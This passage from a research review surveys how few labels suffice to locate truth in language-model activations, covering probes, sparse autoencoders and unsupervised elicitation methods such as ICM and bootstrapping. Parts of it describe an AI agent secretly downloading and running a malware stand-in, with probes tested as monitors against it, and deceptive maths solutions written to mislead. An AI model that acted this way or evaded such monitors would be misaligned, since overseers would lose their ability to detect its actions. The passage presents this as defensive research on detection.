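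The labelled examples mattered most on TruthfulQA. For the three smaller models, Armstrong and colleagues found that a direction taken from ARC-Challenge raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by only 5 to 13 points, compared with 38 to 45 for one taken from TruthfulQA itself. The fifty questions may have allowed the method to pick up features of the true answers in this benchmark, such as their cautious wording.

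*Revealing economic facts* (2025) studies economic statistics instead of truth. It compares the answers language models write when asked directly with estimates from a linear model trained on their activations. With a few dozen labels, the linear model often gave better estimates than the written answers, especially for less common statistics. The language models had 1 to 70 billion parameters.

Armstrong and colleagues found that the directions for different tasks were nearly unrelated. They compared the directions for ARC-Challenge, biology exam questions and TruthfulQA using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs were below 0.17, and the highest was 0.31. They infer that models represent the correctness of an answer in several independent ways.

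Some of this separation is probably noise. By the arithmetic above, two directions for the same task, each estimated from its own fifty questions, would have a cosine of only about 0.6. The directions may also differ because the wrong answers in each benchmark differ in style. Both explanations are consistent with a single notion of truth in the model.

### Model size

Tyagi and Heimersheim repeated their spam experiment on Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models often did better with the same number of spam examples, most clearly when there were ten or fewer. There were exceptions, such as on text messages, where the 1.7-billion-parameter model did better than the 4-billion-parameter one.

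Armstrong and colleagues found a similar pattern on ARC-Challenge, where fifty questions gave 61.1% accuracy on Qwen-2.5-1.5B and 80.0% on Qwen-2.5-7B. But a larger model has more scientific knowledge, so its accuracy would be higher with any number of labels. Showing that it needs fewer labels would require comparing how many each model takes to get close to its own plateau. Tyagi and Heimersheim's filter removes part of this problem by leaving out emails that the model misclassifies, so their evidence is more relevant, though it concerns spam.

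### Many datasets, few examples from each

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) varied both the number of datasets and the number of examples. The first probe, a logistic regression trained only on TruthfulQA using Llama-2-7B-Chat, scored 82.3% on held-out TruthfulQA questions but 54.4% on eight other datasets. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63.3% on those eight.

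They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task, among them reading comprehension, arithmetic and sentiment. The eight test datasets, made up of short factual questions, summaries and sentence completions, belonged to none of the 14. The results for three models were as follows:

| Model | Asking the model | Probability of the answer | Logistic regression | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
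| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 64.8% | 60.9% | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 72.7% | 66.1% | 72.6% | 73.9% |
| Mistral-7B (pretrained) | 59.1% | 64.3% | 72.2% | 77.1% |

The pretrained model has by far the largest gap between its best probe and its output, at 12.8 points, compared with 1.2 for the larger chat model. Perhaps post-training trains a model to output judgements that it already represents. The evidence for this is weak, because there are only three models and they also differ in size and maker.

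Liu and colleagues found that ten examples per dataset (410 labels in total) gave about the same accuracy on new tasks as 800 per dataset (nearly 33,000 labels). Accuracy generally rose as they added tasks. The greater variety of tasks probably accounts for most of that rise, since eighty times as many labels from the same datasets made so little difference. Some of the rise could also come from the added tasks happening to resemble the test tasks.

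The figure of 410 leaves out most of the labels used. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention module, and chose which heads to read using 100 further labelled examples from each dataset, or 4,100 in all. They used still more to tune two settings of the probe. Fitting the final probe therefore takes few labels, but a researcher with only 410 could not have repeated the whole procedure.

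If the labels only have to point to truth, it makes sense that variety helps, because an accidental regularity that predicts the labels in one dataset may fail in another. But a classifier that learned a separate cue for each kind of task would also improve with variety.

The accuracy on new tasks is evidence against such a patchwork, unless the tasks share a cue. One possible cue is the writing style of GPT models. GPT-4 wrote the false answers for four of the eight test datasets, and GPT models also wrote those for several training datasets, so a probe could learn to recognise their style. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on data that included news summaries, it distinguished true summaries from false ones 99.4% of the time, which is so high that it may have relied on style instead of facts. But style doesn't seem to explain the accuracy on new tasks. On Mistral-7B, the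 difference-in-means probe averages 76.9% on the four datasets with false answers by GPT-4 and 77.3% on the other four.

A result from the fine-tuned model also supports the view that labels point to a distinction the model already has. Liu and colleagues applied the probes they had fitted to the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, unchanged, to the fine-tuned model's activations. Accuracy rose from 69.2% to 75.2% for logistic regression and from 70.5% to 74.5% for difference-in-means. Fine-tuning on labelled examples thus seems to have strengthened a distinction along much the same direction rather than creating a new one elsewhere.

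### Looking the concept up in a list

If a model stores truth as one concept among many, a list of its concepts should reduce the number of labels needed to find truth. Sparse autoencoders are meant to produce such a list. They are separate networks trained, without labels, to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, ideally with one feature per concept. If one of 131,000 features tracked truth perfectly and the rest were at chance, about 22 labels would be enough to find it.

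In practice the list has not helped. On Gemma-2-9B, across more than 100 classification tasks, probes on these features beat ordinary probes on some datasets but gave no average gain, even when labels were scarce. Adding these probes to a set of ordinary methods and using validation data to pick the best one for each task brought no consistent improvement either. Only a few of the tasks concerned truth, such as judging answers from TruthfulQA. Most concerned other topics, such as whether a headline mentions China or which sport an athlete plays.

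One reason may be that the features are narrower than concepts. The best feature for detecting the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, because it responded to the English words. Truth could likewise be split across separate features for different subjects or phrasings.

Ordinary probes may also get the same benefit without a list, because standard training discourages large weights and so steers a probe towards directions along which the activations vary strongly. If truth is prominent, a probe will find it from a few labels with or without the list. The failure of sparse autoencoders is therefore weak evidence against the idea that models contain ready-made concepts. It is stronger evidence against the hope that researchers can list those concepts and identify truth by its label in the list.

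One of these features also shows that a cue found quickly with few labels can be misleading. It separated texts by people from texts by ChatGPT in one dataset with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop.

### Controls for a fast learning curve

If a probe detected full stops rather than truth, its accuracy could also rise steeply with the first few labels and level off early. Further comparisons are needed to show that pretraining supplied the concept, and most of these studies lack them. Tyagi and Heimersheim compared kinds of probe and mixes of training data. Liu and colleagues compared their probes with the model's outputs and with fine-tuning. Neither study tested an untrained network, a text-only classifier or random directions. The tests of sparse autoencoders compared methods for reading the same activations,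 so they can't show where the information in those activations came from.

An untrained network still carries information about which words a text contains, but none about the world. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* used one as a control and found that truth probes on it stayed near chance, so pretraining matters for simple statements about animals. The same may not hold for Liu and colleagues' 41 datasets, because a classifier might partly solve some of them from word choice. Training probes on both the pretrained and untrained networks at every label count would help test this. If accuracy rose just as fast on the untrained network, the probes would be learning from word choice.

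A text-only classifier tests for such cues more directly. In its study of moral concepts during pretraining, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses one based on TF-IDF, a count of each word weighted by its rarity. One of its tests requires a probe to beat this classifier by at least ten percentage points. Cues in the text can be very strong. In one task from *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), the correct label depends on whether an identifier exists in a fixed knowledge base. For Qwen, the identifier a question was about was enough on its own to give an AUROC of 0.98.

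Comparing probes with random directions matters most when researchers choose among many places in a model to read from. Llama-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 attention heads. If none of them carried information about truth, the best of 1,024 probes would still score about 66% by luck on 100 validation examples. Liu and colleagues tested their final probe on other data, so this luck doesn't inflate their reported accuracy. Putting random directions through the same selection would show how much the selection contributes to the result.

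Studies that predict whether a model's own answer is correct have used more extensive controls, which usually shrink the advantage of activations. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the probe signal on average across 14 models. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, adding activations to information from the output raised AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that activations predicted correctness at most about three percentage points better than features of the prompt, such as the question's category, and 2.5 points worse on obscure questions.

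Even a signal that survives these controls may have little to do with what that model knows. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict from the question whether a model would answer correctly. On standard tests, probes that read a different model's activations did about as well as probes that read the model's own. Ashuach and colleagues suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. If so, a few labels could be enough to find something like a question's difficulty, which many models represent. Telling this apart from a model's own knowledge requires questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong.

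## Replacing human labels with the model's own

If labels only point to a concept that a model already has, the model might be able to supply the labels itself. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced a method for this, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It takes a set of unlabelled claims and searches for the true/false labels that fit together best according to a pretrained model. Researchers then fine-tune the model on the labelled claims or put them in a prompt as examples.

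ICM uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to the words "True" and "False", not the model's activations. If the resulting labels are accurate, the information must have come from the model, or from how the researchers chose the claims and set up the search.

### Scoring a set of labels

Each claim $x_i$ goes into a template that ends "I think this Claim is", and its label $y_i$ is "True" or "False". The main part of the score is called mutual predictability:

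$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big).$$

Here $D$ is the set of labelled claims and $\theta$ is the model. To compute one term, the researcher puts all the other claims and their labels in the prompt and reads off the probability of the remaining label. The sum is high when the labels follow a rule that the model can infer from the examples.

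"Label everything True" is also a rule that a model can infer. ICM therefore counts contradictions as well:

$$\mathcal{I}(D) = \sum_i\sum_j c(x_i,y_i,x_j,y_j),$$

where $c$ is 1 if two labels contradict each other and 0 otherwise. The researchers supply simple rules for this, such as that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be correct. The total score is $U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$, with $\alpha$ usually starting at 50.

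Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works. The probabilities below are invented. Each is the probability of a label given the other three. For simplicity, all four labels in each row have the same probability.

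| Labels for claims 1–4 | Probability of each label | $\mathcal{P}_\theta$ | $\mathcal{I}$ | $U$ with $\alpha=1$ | $U$ with $\alpha=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.4 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −1.4 | −71 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.8 | −241 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.2 | −14 |

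The labels in the first row fit the model's concept of "harmless". The second row reverses all of them and is just as consistent, but it scores lower because the model gives the word "True" a higher probability after true claims. This difference in score is an advantage over Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which can't distinguish a set of answers from its exact reverse.

The last row contains two contradictions, and the formula counts each one twice, once in each order. With $\alpha=1$ this penalty is enough to keep the row from scoring best, but with $\alpha=50$ the row gets the best score in the table. Wen and colleagues found that maximising $U$ alone left many contradictions in the labels, so ICM also repairs them directly.

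There are $2^n$ ways to label $n$ claims, too many to score, so ICM searches step by step. It first gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight. It then picks a claim, gives it the label that the model finds more probable given the current labels, and looks for contradictions. For a contradictory pair, it tries every consistent combination of the two labels and keeps the one with the highest score. ICM keeps the change if $U$ has risen. If $U$ has changed by a negative amount $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$. The temperature $T$ falls during the search, so ICM accepts fewer bad changes over time. It can also relabel a claim later. When all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions, fell only moderately.

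### Own labels against golden and human ones

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three tasks. For GSM8K, the model judges whether a proposed solution to a school maths problem is correct. For TruthfulQA, it judges proposed answers, and for Alpaca, it judges which of two responses to a user is more helpful and harmless. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3.1 models on between 2,000 and 2,600 examples, using the 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other two tasks.

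| Task | Zero-shot | CCS probe | Fine-tuned on GPT-4o's labels | Fine-tuned on ICM labels | Fine-tuned on benchmark labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% (golden) |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% (golden) |
| Alpaca | 50% | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdsourced) |

On the first two tasks, the model's own labels were about as good for training as golden ones. On Alpaca they were better than crowdsourced labels, but those were noisy because they came from one annotator per example, whereas the test labels are the majority vote of four. The experiment therefore doesn't show how ICM compares with careful human labels. Model size also mattered, since ICM did moderately worse than golden labels on TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter model.

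Wen and colleagues tested whether any labels as accurate as ICM's would work as well. They flipped some of the correct labels at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. In prompts, the randomly flipped labels always did substantially worse. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) found the same on four datasets about the values of different groups, such as people from particular countries. There too, ICM's labels did as well as golden ones overall, though they brought no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia and made the results for Brazil worse.

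This is good evidence that the labels point to something already in the model. If labels taught a new concept, random errors should do less damage than systematic ones, since random errors tend to cancel out while systematic errors teach a wrong rule. ICM's errors are presumably systematic, but the model would make them anyway, so they don't obscure which concept the labels refer to. For the same reason, training on ICM's labels provides no signal for correcting those errors.

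### A task that people do badly

A model's own labels would be most useful where people can't supply good ones. Wen and colleagues simulated this with pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, where the task is to say which post the man wrote. Five annotators were right on 60% of 100 test pairs. ICM reached 80%, the same as golden labels, while prompts containing the annotators' labels did not bring out the model's full ability.

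The result shows that a model's own labels can be better than human ones. But the annotators did not share a strong, wrong theory about how men and women write. If they had, the pretraining text would have contained that theory, and labels that followed it might also have been highly predictable from one another.

Wen and colleagues then trained an assistant without human labels. They had the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". They trained a reward model, which scores responses, on these labels and used it to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. For a second assistant, they used a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. Another reward model, from Claude 4 Opus, then judged both assistants. The two did equally well on average,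 but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. Human preferences may still have influenced the evaluation, because the judge was a production reward model.

Comparing the reward models shows more clearly where human labels help. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, ICM's labels did slightly better than the same number of human ones. The unsupervised reward model also did better in an earlier version of the Haiku experiment that Anthropic had described. For Claude 4 Sonnet, 5,000 human labels did better on average than ICM's. Much of the difference came from two hard test sets on which most of the reward models were close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. On these sets, the model seems to have either learned something from the human labels or used an ability that its own labels had not drawn out.

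### Poems about the sun, and moral judgements

To show where ICM fails, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and asked Llama 3.1 70B to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing.

ICM should fail here, since a method could find this preference without labels only by cheating. A 70-billion-parameter model can surely tell whether a poem mentions the sun, and labels based on the sun would be easy to predict from one another. But the prompt is about which poem is better, and nothing connects that to the sun. ICM finds a rule that is both coherent and prominent given the prompt. It had no labels, and a handful could have pointed it to the sun.

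*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral judgements with four pretrained models. On a sample of everyday moral judgements, ICM's labels agreed with people at least 81% of the time for every model. On a second benchmark, the results varied with the kind of judgement. Compared with zero-shot prompting, ICM raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 65% to 86% on common-sense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant.

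The answers marked correct on these benchmarks are the annotators' opinions, so ICM recovered common human opinion from pretrained models without any labels. That is useful for predicting moral opinion, but someone using ICM to find truth could get common opinion instead.

### What coherence can guarantee

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain why labels that fit together should also be accurate. They define the coherence of a labelling as

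$$\chi = \sum_n \log_2 P\big(y_n \mid x_n,\,(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_{n-1},y_{n-1})\big).$$

Each term in this sum uses only the labels before it, whereas each term in mutual predictability uses all the other labels. If the order of the examples doesn't affect the model, the sum is the log probability of the entire labelling. Its negative, $-\chi$, is then a code length in bits, like Voita and Titov's, but with the language model in place of the probe.

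The most coherent set of answers can differ from the set made up of the most popular answer to each question. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, mayonnaise on both burgers and fries is the most probable combination, at 30%, and the remaining 70% is split evenly among four combinations of other sauces. Mustard is more common than mayonnaise on burgers (35% against 30%), and ketchup is more common on fries, but mayonnaise on both is the more coherent answer because mustard with ketchup has a probability of only 17.5%.

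The same effect could favour truth if errors are scattered. But it won't necessarily favour truth over false beliefs that are consistent with each other, as Krestnikov found with one consistent false rule.

Qiu and colleagues do prove a guarantee. If a researcher checks $N$ randomly chosen claims against correct labels, then with probability $1-\delta$ the accuracy on those claims differs from the accuracy on all claims by at most

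$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi+\log_2 e+\log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The bound holds for every possible labelling at once, and it is tighter for more coherent ones. A labelling that takes only 10 bits to describe needs about 1,290 checked claims to guarantee a difference of at most ten percentage points with 95% confidence. With no checked claims, the bound guarantees nothing. To cover methods without labels, Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the pretraining text can be treated as if it had supplied correct examples of the task. Whether this holds for truth depends on how often that text was right.

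They also report an experiment in which GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard maths problems and deceptive ones that were wrong but meant to convince. A model with only 600 million parameters assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it scored each solution by itself. However, honest solutions to related problems made one another more predictable than deceptive ones did. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a related measure as a training reward. Training with this reward restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious fine-tuning, even though the reward came from a model with 135 million parameters. The lies in these experiments did not have to agree with one another, whereas common misconceptions often do.

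### Random labels and bootstrapping

ICM combines several components, but much simpler methods do almost as well. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) tested the components one at a time on the same datasets and models.

They first put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. This recovered between 53% and 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many golden labels. On Alpaca, one example with a random label came within a percentage point of golden few-shot prompting. On GSM8K, four random labels raised accuracy by about ten points, but it then plateaued at around 61%, while golden labels raised it to 68%. But on the blog posts, random labels did significantly worse than no examples.

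Random labels carry no information about which claims are true, so they can only show the model what kind of question to answer and in what form. Much of the gap between zero-shot prompting and golden labels therefore comes from the model not producing the right kind of answer, so hidden knowledge that labels bring out can't explain all of it. For example, the original ICM prompts ended with a blank space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number. Removing the space improved accuracy both with and without examples.

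The next method was bootstrapping, in which the model first labels some claims with zero-shot prompting. Eight of those predictions, half "True" and half "False", become worked examples in a prompt for labelling new claims. Up to 128 of the new predictions then serve as examples in a longer prompt. On TruthfulQA, each round brought accuracy closer to that of golden labels, while on GSM8K accuracy didn't improve much until the second round. Using only the most confident predictions as examples added little by the end.

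Shrivastava and colleagues got their best results by also removing contradictions after each round. This recovered 83% to 100% of the gap with prompting, and 91% to 99% when they fine-tuned the model on its own labels. The version of ICM used for the Claude assistant already worked much like this. It started from the model's own predictions, then repeatedly fine-tuned the model on one part of the data and relabelled the rest. It resolved contradictions in favour of the most confident prediction.

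Bootstrapping adds no outside judgement, so its gains must come from the model. Removing contradictions does need outside information, because somebody has to specify which claims contradict each other. That information can improve accuracy. Suppose a model's scores for true and false claims each follow a bell curve, with averages one standard deviation apart. The best cut-off then classifies 69% of single claims correctly, but choosing the higher-scoring claim from a pair with one true and one false claim is right 76% of the time. On Alpaca and GSM8K, fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions with the contradictions removed nearly matched golden labels without bootstrapping.

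Golden labels pulled ahead on larger training sets. GSM8K and Alpaca have over ten times as many labelled examples as Wen and colleagues used. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained on the full sets, of around 30,000 examples, accuracy with golden labels rose by about ten points. Accuracy with the model's own labels mostly didn't rise, and in some runs it collapsed to between 50% and 55%. (They did not test ICM at this size.)

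They conclude that large fine-tuning runs probably teach the model something new. The collapses show that training on the model's own labels can be unstable, which would also widen the gap. But instability can't explain why accuracy kept improving with golden labels. If those labels only helped the model identify a concept it already had, accuracy should have leveled off long before 30,000 examples. So the close match between own and golden labels holds for a few thousand labels on these tasks, and it doesn't show that the model already knew everything labels could teach it.

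### Trouble with the original results

Shrivastava and colleagues also tried to reproduce ICM with its published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels climbed to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before ICM had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, accuracy peaked at about 65% and declined to 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched their own, and other researchers reported similar problems.

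Stopping the search when accuracy peaks would fix this, but finding that point requires labels. Qiu and colleagues had the same problem with a related search on GSM8K, using a small post-trained model. Accuracy on the problems being labelled started at 24.9% and ended at 35.6%, but accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%. They suspect that the search can settle on answers that are highly coherent but mostly wrong.

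These failures don't mean that the original results were wrong. One of Wen's co-authors had replicated them with different code on the pretrained Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Alizadeh and colleagues got good labels from four other models. Bootstrapping also reaches similar accuracy more simply, so it is doubtful whether ICM's elaborate search is worth the extra computation. Each step needs a new prediction for every claim labelled so far, so the number of predictions grows with the square of the number of claims. ICM took hours on four high-end chips to label 256 claims with a 70-billion-parameter model, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

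The result on TruthfulQA has a separate problem. Wen and colleagues describe its consistency rule as "two different answers cannot both be true". According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule as implemented uses the golden labels. Answers to the same question must receive the same label if their golden labels match, and opposite labels if they differ. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, and the benchmark counts London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all as false. Under the rule, ICM can label all four true or all four false, but it cannot label only one of them true. If the model correctly labels London false, the other three are then labeled correctly too, even if the model could not have judged them itself.

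The rule can raise accuracy considerably. If a model judges each of five answers correctly 75% of the time, and its errors are independent, a majority vote over the five would be right 90% of the time. ICM doesn't take a vote, but the rule ties the labels together, so the answers the model labels with high confidence can determine the labels of the others. The rule applies only to the training labels, so the 90.9% in the table is still accuracy on separate test questions. But the result isn't unsupervised, so GSM8K is cleaner evidence that a model's own labels can match golden ones.

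TruthfulQA may also make the task too easy for every method. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) studies how the wording of answers in truthfulness benchmarks can reveal the correct label. Its comparison set of 131 questions on neutral topics excludes yes/no questions about misconceptions, because the true answers to such questions tend to contain a negation and a model could do well on them by preferring answers that deny something.

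### Three stress tests

The datasets in these experiments suit methods that use no labels. True and false claims are about equally common, every claim has an objective answer, and no other feature stands out more than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* removes these conditions one at a time. It tests zero-shot, random-label and bootstrapped prompting, two unsupervised probes (CCS and the first principal component), and an easy-to-hard probe trained on labelled number comparisons. All of these methods use pretrained Llama 3.1 models. ICM required too much compute to include, so the paper uses bootstrapped prompting as a proxy.

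The first test adds distractors to GSM8K. The model must choose the better of two solutions, one correct and one wrong. One of the two, picked at random, also has a distractor, a feature unrelated to correctness.

| Distractor | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| The prompt mentions a professor who agrees with one solution | falls by over 10 points |
| One solution has extra or altered punctuation | changes by less than 5 points |
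| One solution is in the past or future tense | changes by less than 2 points |

The more a distractor matters to a reader, the more damage it does. An expert's opinion was the most harmful of the three distractors, which is a problem for anyone trying to separate truth from opinion. The clustering method of Laurito and colleagues had helped with random words in the prompt, but it made no appreciable difference to the professor's influence.

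A second version of the test uses distractors that occur naturally. LIAR is a collection of political statements with fact-checkers' verdicts. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched its political leaning, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method still sorted the statements by political leaning, although a prompt had been enough to steer ICM away from the sun. When the prompt asked which comments on news sites were sexually explicit, most methods separated toxic comments from others at least as well as they separated explicit ones.

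The easy-to-hard probe also failed on LIAR. It was trained on labels about numbers, which have no political leaning, so the training could not steer the probe toward or away from tracking politics.

### Lopsided and unanswerable data

Many practical uses involve detecting something rare, such as an attack among thousands of harmless actions. The second stress test uses sequences of ten computer commands issued by an AI agent that was either honestly working on a task or secretly downloading and running a harmless stand-in for malware. The training data were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, and the methods had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones.

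When 99% or 100% of the training data was safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, scoring 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model. This probe isn't trained on the commands, so the proportion that are safe doesn't affect it. On the 8-billion-parameter model it scored only 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS reached on that model with balanced data.

The 0.87 is some of the best evidence here that labels identify a concept the model already has. Comparisons of numbers contain nothing about malware, so the probe can't have learned to recognise malware from them. It more likely learned to detect whether the answer at the end of the prompt is correct, and relied on the model's existing knowledge of malware. The smaller model evidently had more information about the commands than the probe extracted, so the labels on numbers seem to have identified the concept less accurately in that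 model.

All the results on commands call for caution because a method might partly detect which model wrote the commands. At least one command came from a weaker model in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. Performance was low even with balanced training data. In their summary of the same study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this to distractors such as answer length.

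Lopsided training data did less harm on GSM8K. CCS and the first principal component did significantly worse than with balanced data when every training solution was correct, but as well or better when every solution was wrong. This difference is strange because the usual normalisation should remove truth along with the answer word in both cases. Perhaps wrong solutions vary more in how obviously wrong they are, which would leave some variation for the methods to find, but the study doesn't test this.

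The third test mixes GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to wrong ones and middling scores to opinions. The study measures this as the share of the variance in all scores that comes from variation within the maths solutions:

$$\frac{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2},$$

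where $G$ stands for the scores on GSM8K, $P$ for those on the political claims, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ for their averages. The measure approaches 100% if all opinions get the same middling score, and it is 50% if a method treats opinions just like maths.

Every method without labels on the task itself scored below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. If the two averages are equal, even a score of 60% means that the political scores are 82% as spread out as the maths scores. CCS scored low because it mostly separated maths from politics. Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapping ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

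The concern about coherence would lead us to expect this last result. Each liberal opinion is easy to predict from the others, so a method that feeds the model its own answers can settle on them with great confidence. A researcher could not tell from that confidence alone that the questions had no factual answer.

### Combining weak sources of evidence

Canavan and colleagues hoped that combinations of methods would be more robust. One combined probe jointly minimises the CCS loss on the hard examples and the error on the labelled number comparisons. The unlabelled examples should reveal which features are prominent in the task, and the labels should exclude those unrelated to truth.

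They also built ensembles that add up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, which are either random directions or principal components. One weighting method uses consensus and flips any probe that disagrees with the rest on more than half the examples. The other gives more weight to probes that do well on the number comparisons. An ensemble of principal components can include truth even if it is only the fifth most prominent feature.

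On LIAR, only the ensembles of principal components followed factual correctness more than political leaning. They did not do so on the news comments, and neither ensembles nor combined probes fixed the overconfidence about political opinions. No method was reliable on all three tests. The study did not test whether methods that fine-tune the model would do better.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a later project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, found combinations that work much better on a related problem, training a strong model on the unreliable labels of a weaker one. AI agents searched for methods, and the task was to judge which of two chat responses is better. A method's score is the share it recovers of the accuracy gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached at most 0.23,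 while one of the agents' methods reached 0.93.

This method runs CCS on the strong model and uses the weak labels to decide which side of the probe means "better". For this, the weak labels only need to be right more often than wrong. The method then trains the strong model mainly on examples where the probe and the weak labels agree. Finally, it adjusts the model so that its answers are confident and reverse when the two responses are swapped. The labels are used to choose among the model's features, and the rest of the training relies mostly on the model's own consistency.

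The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how much of the gap they had recovered, so correct labels guided the search for the method even though they were never used in training. No such score would be available for a task that nobody can check. When the researchers tried another of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, it improved accuracy by half a point, which is within the noise. They attribute this to the way they asked the pretrained model for its preferences, which gave signals too weak to correct the labels.

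## Whether one direction serves for every kind of truth

A direction learned from a few labels is useful only if it also works on statements that nobody labelled. Twenty labelled sentences about cities may be enough to build a probe for sentences about cities, but people can already check those on a map. The probe is worth having if the model uses the same direction for medicine, arithmetic and its own answers to a user. In early tests, probes transferred well from one topic to another but failed on sentences containing "not".

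### Probes that failed on negation

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 simple statements on six topics, such as animals, companies and inventions. They trained small neural networks to classify statements on five topics as true or false from a model's activations, then tested them on the sixth. The classifiers' accuracy on the sixth topic suggests that the model represents truth in much the same way across topics.

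Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated this on LLaMA-30B and then negated some of the test statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They also tried adding the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training data, along with negated statements from another topic. The ranges below cover three layers.

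| Topic | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, with the extra training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

An accuracy of 37% means that the classifiers mislabeled most of the negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the classifiers had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not elsewhere.

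Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) did no better, with an accuracy between 50% and 57% on pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". At the last layer, the probes gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so they had mostly learned to detect the negation. CCS subtracts the average of each kind of text to prevent this, but these probes were small neural networks, which can use differences that remain after the subtraction.

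Levinstein and Herrmann also raise a conceptual objection that would apply even if probes passed the negation test. Researchers can train probes only on statements they can label with confidence, which excludes claims such as "We are morally responsible for our choices". Among the statements they can use, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being accepted by scientists. An image classifier has a similar problem if every cow in its training data stands on grass and every camel on sand. Adding photographs of cows on sand would fix that, but to separate "true" from "true and verifiable", researchers would need labelled statements that are true but that nobody can verify.

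They also argue that even an accurate probe might extract the truth from a model's activations without reporting what the model holds true. Similarly, a man whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market can make good forecasts by reversing his uncle's tips, but those forecasts are not what the uncle believes. Following Harding (2023), they require that a pattern of activations carry information about truth, that the model use it, and that it can be wrong. Transfer tests address only the first requirement.

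### A direction that reverses under negation

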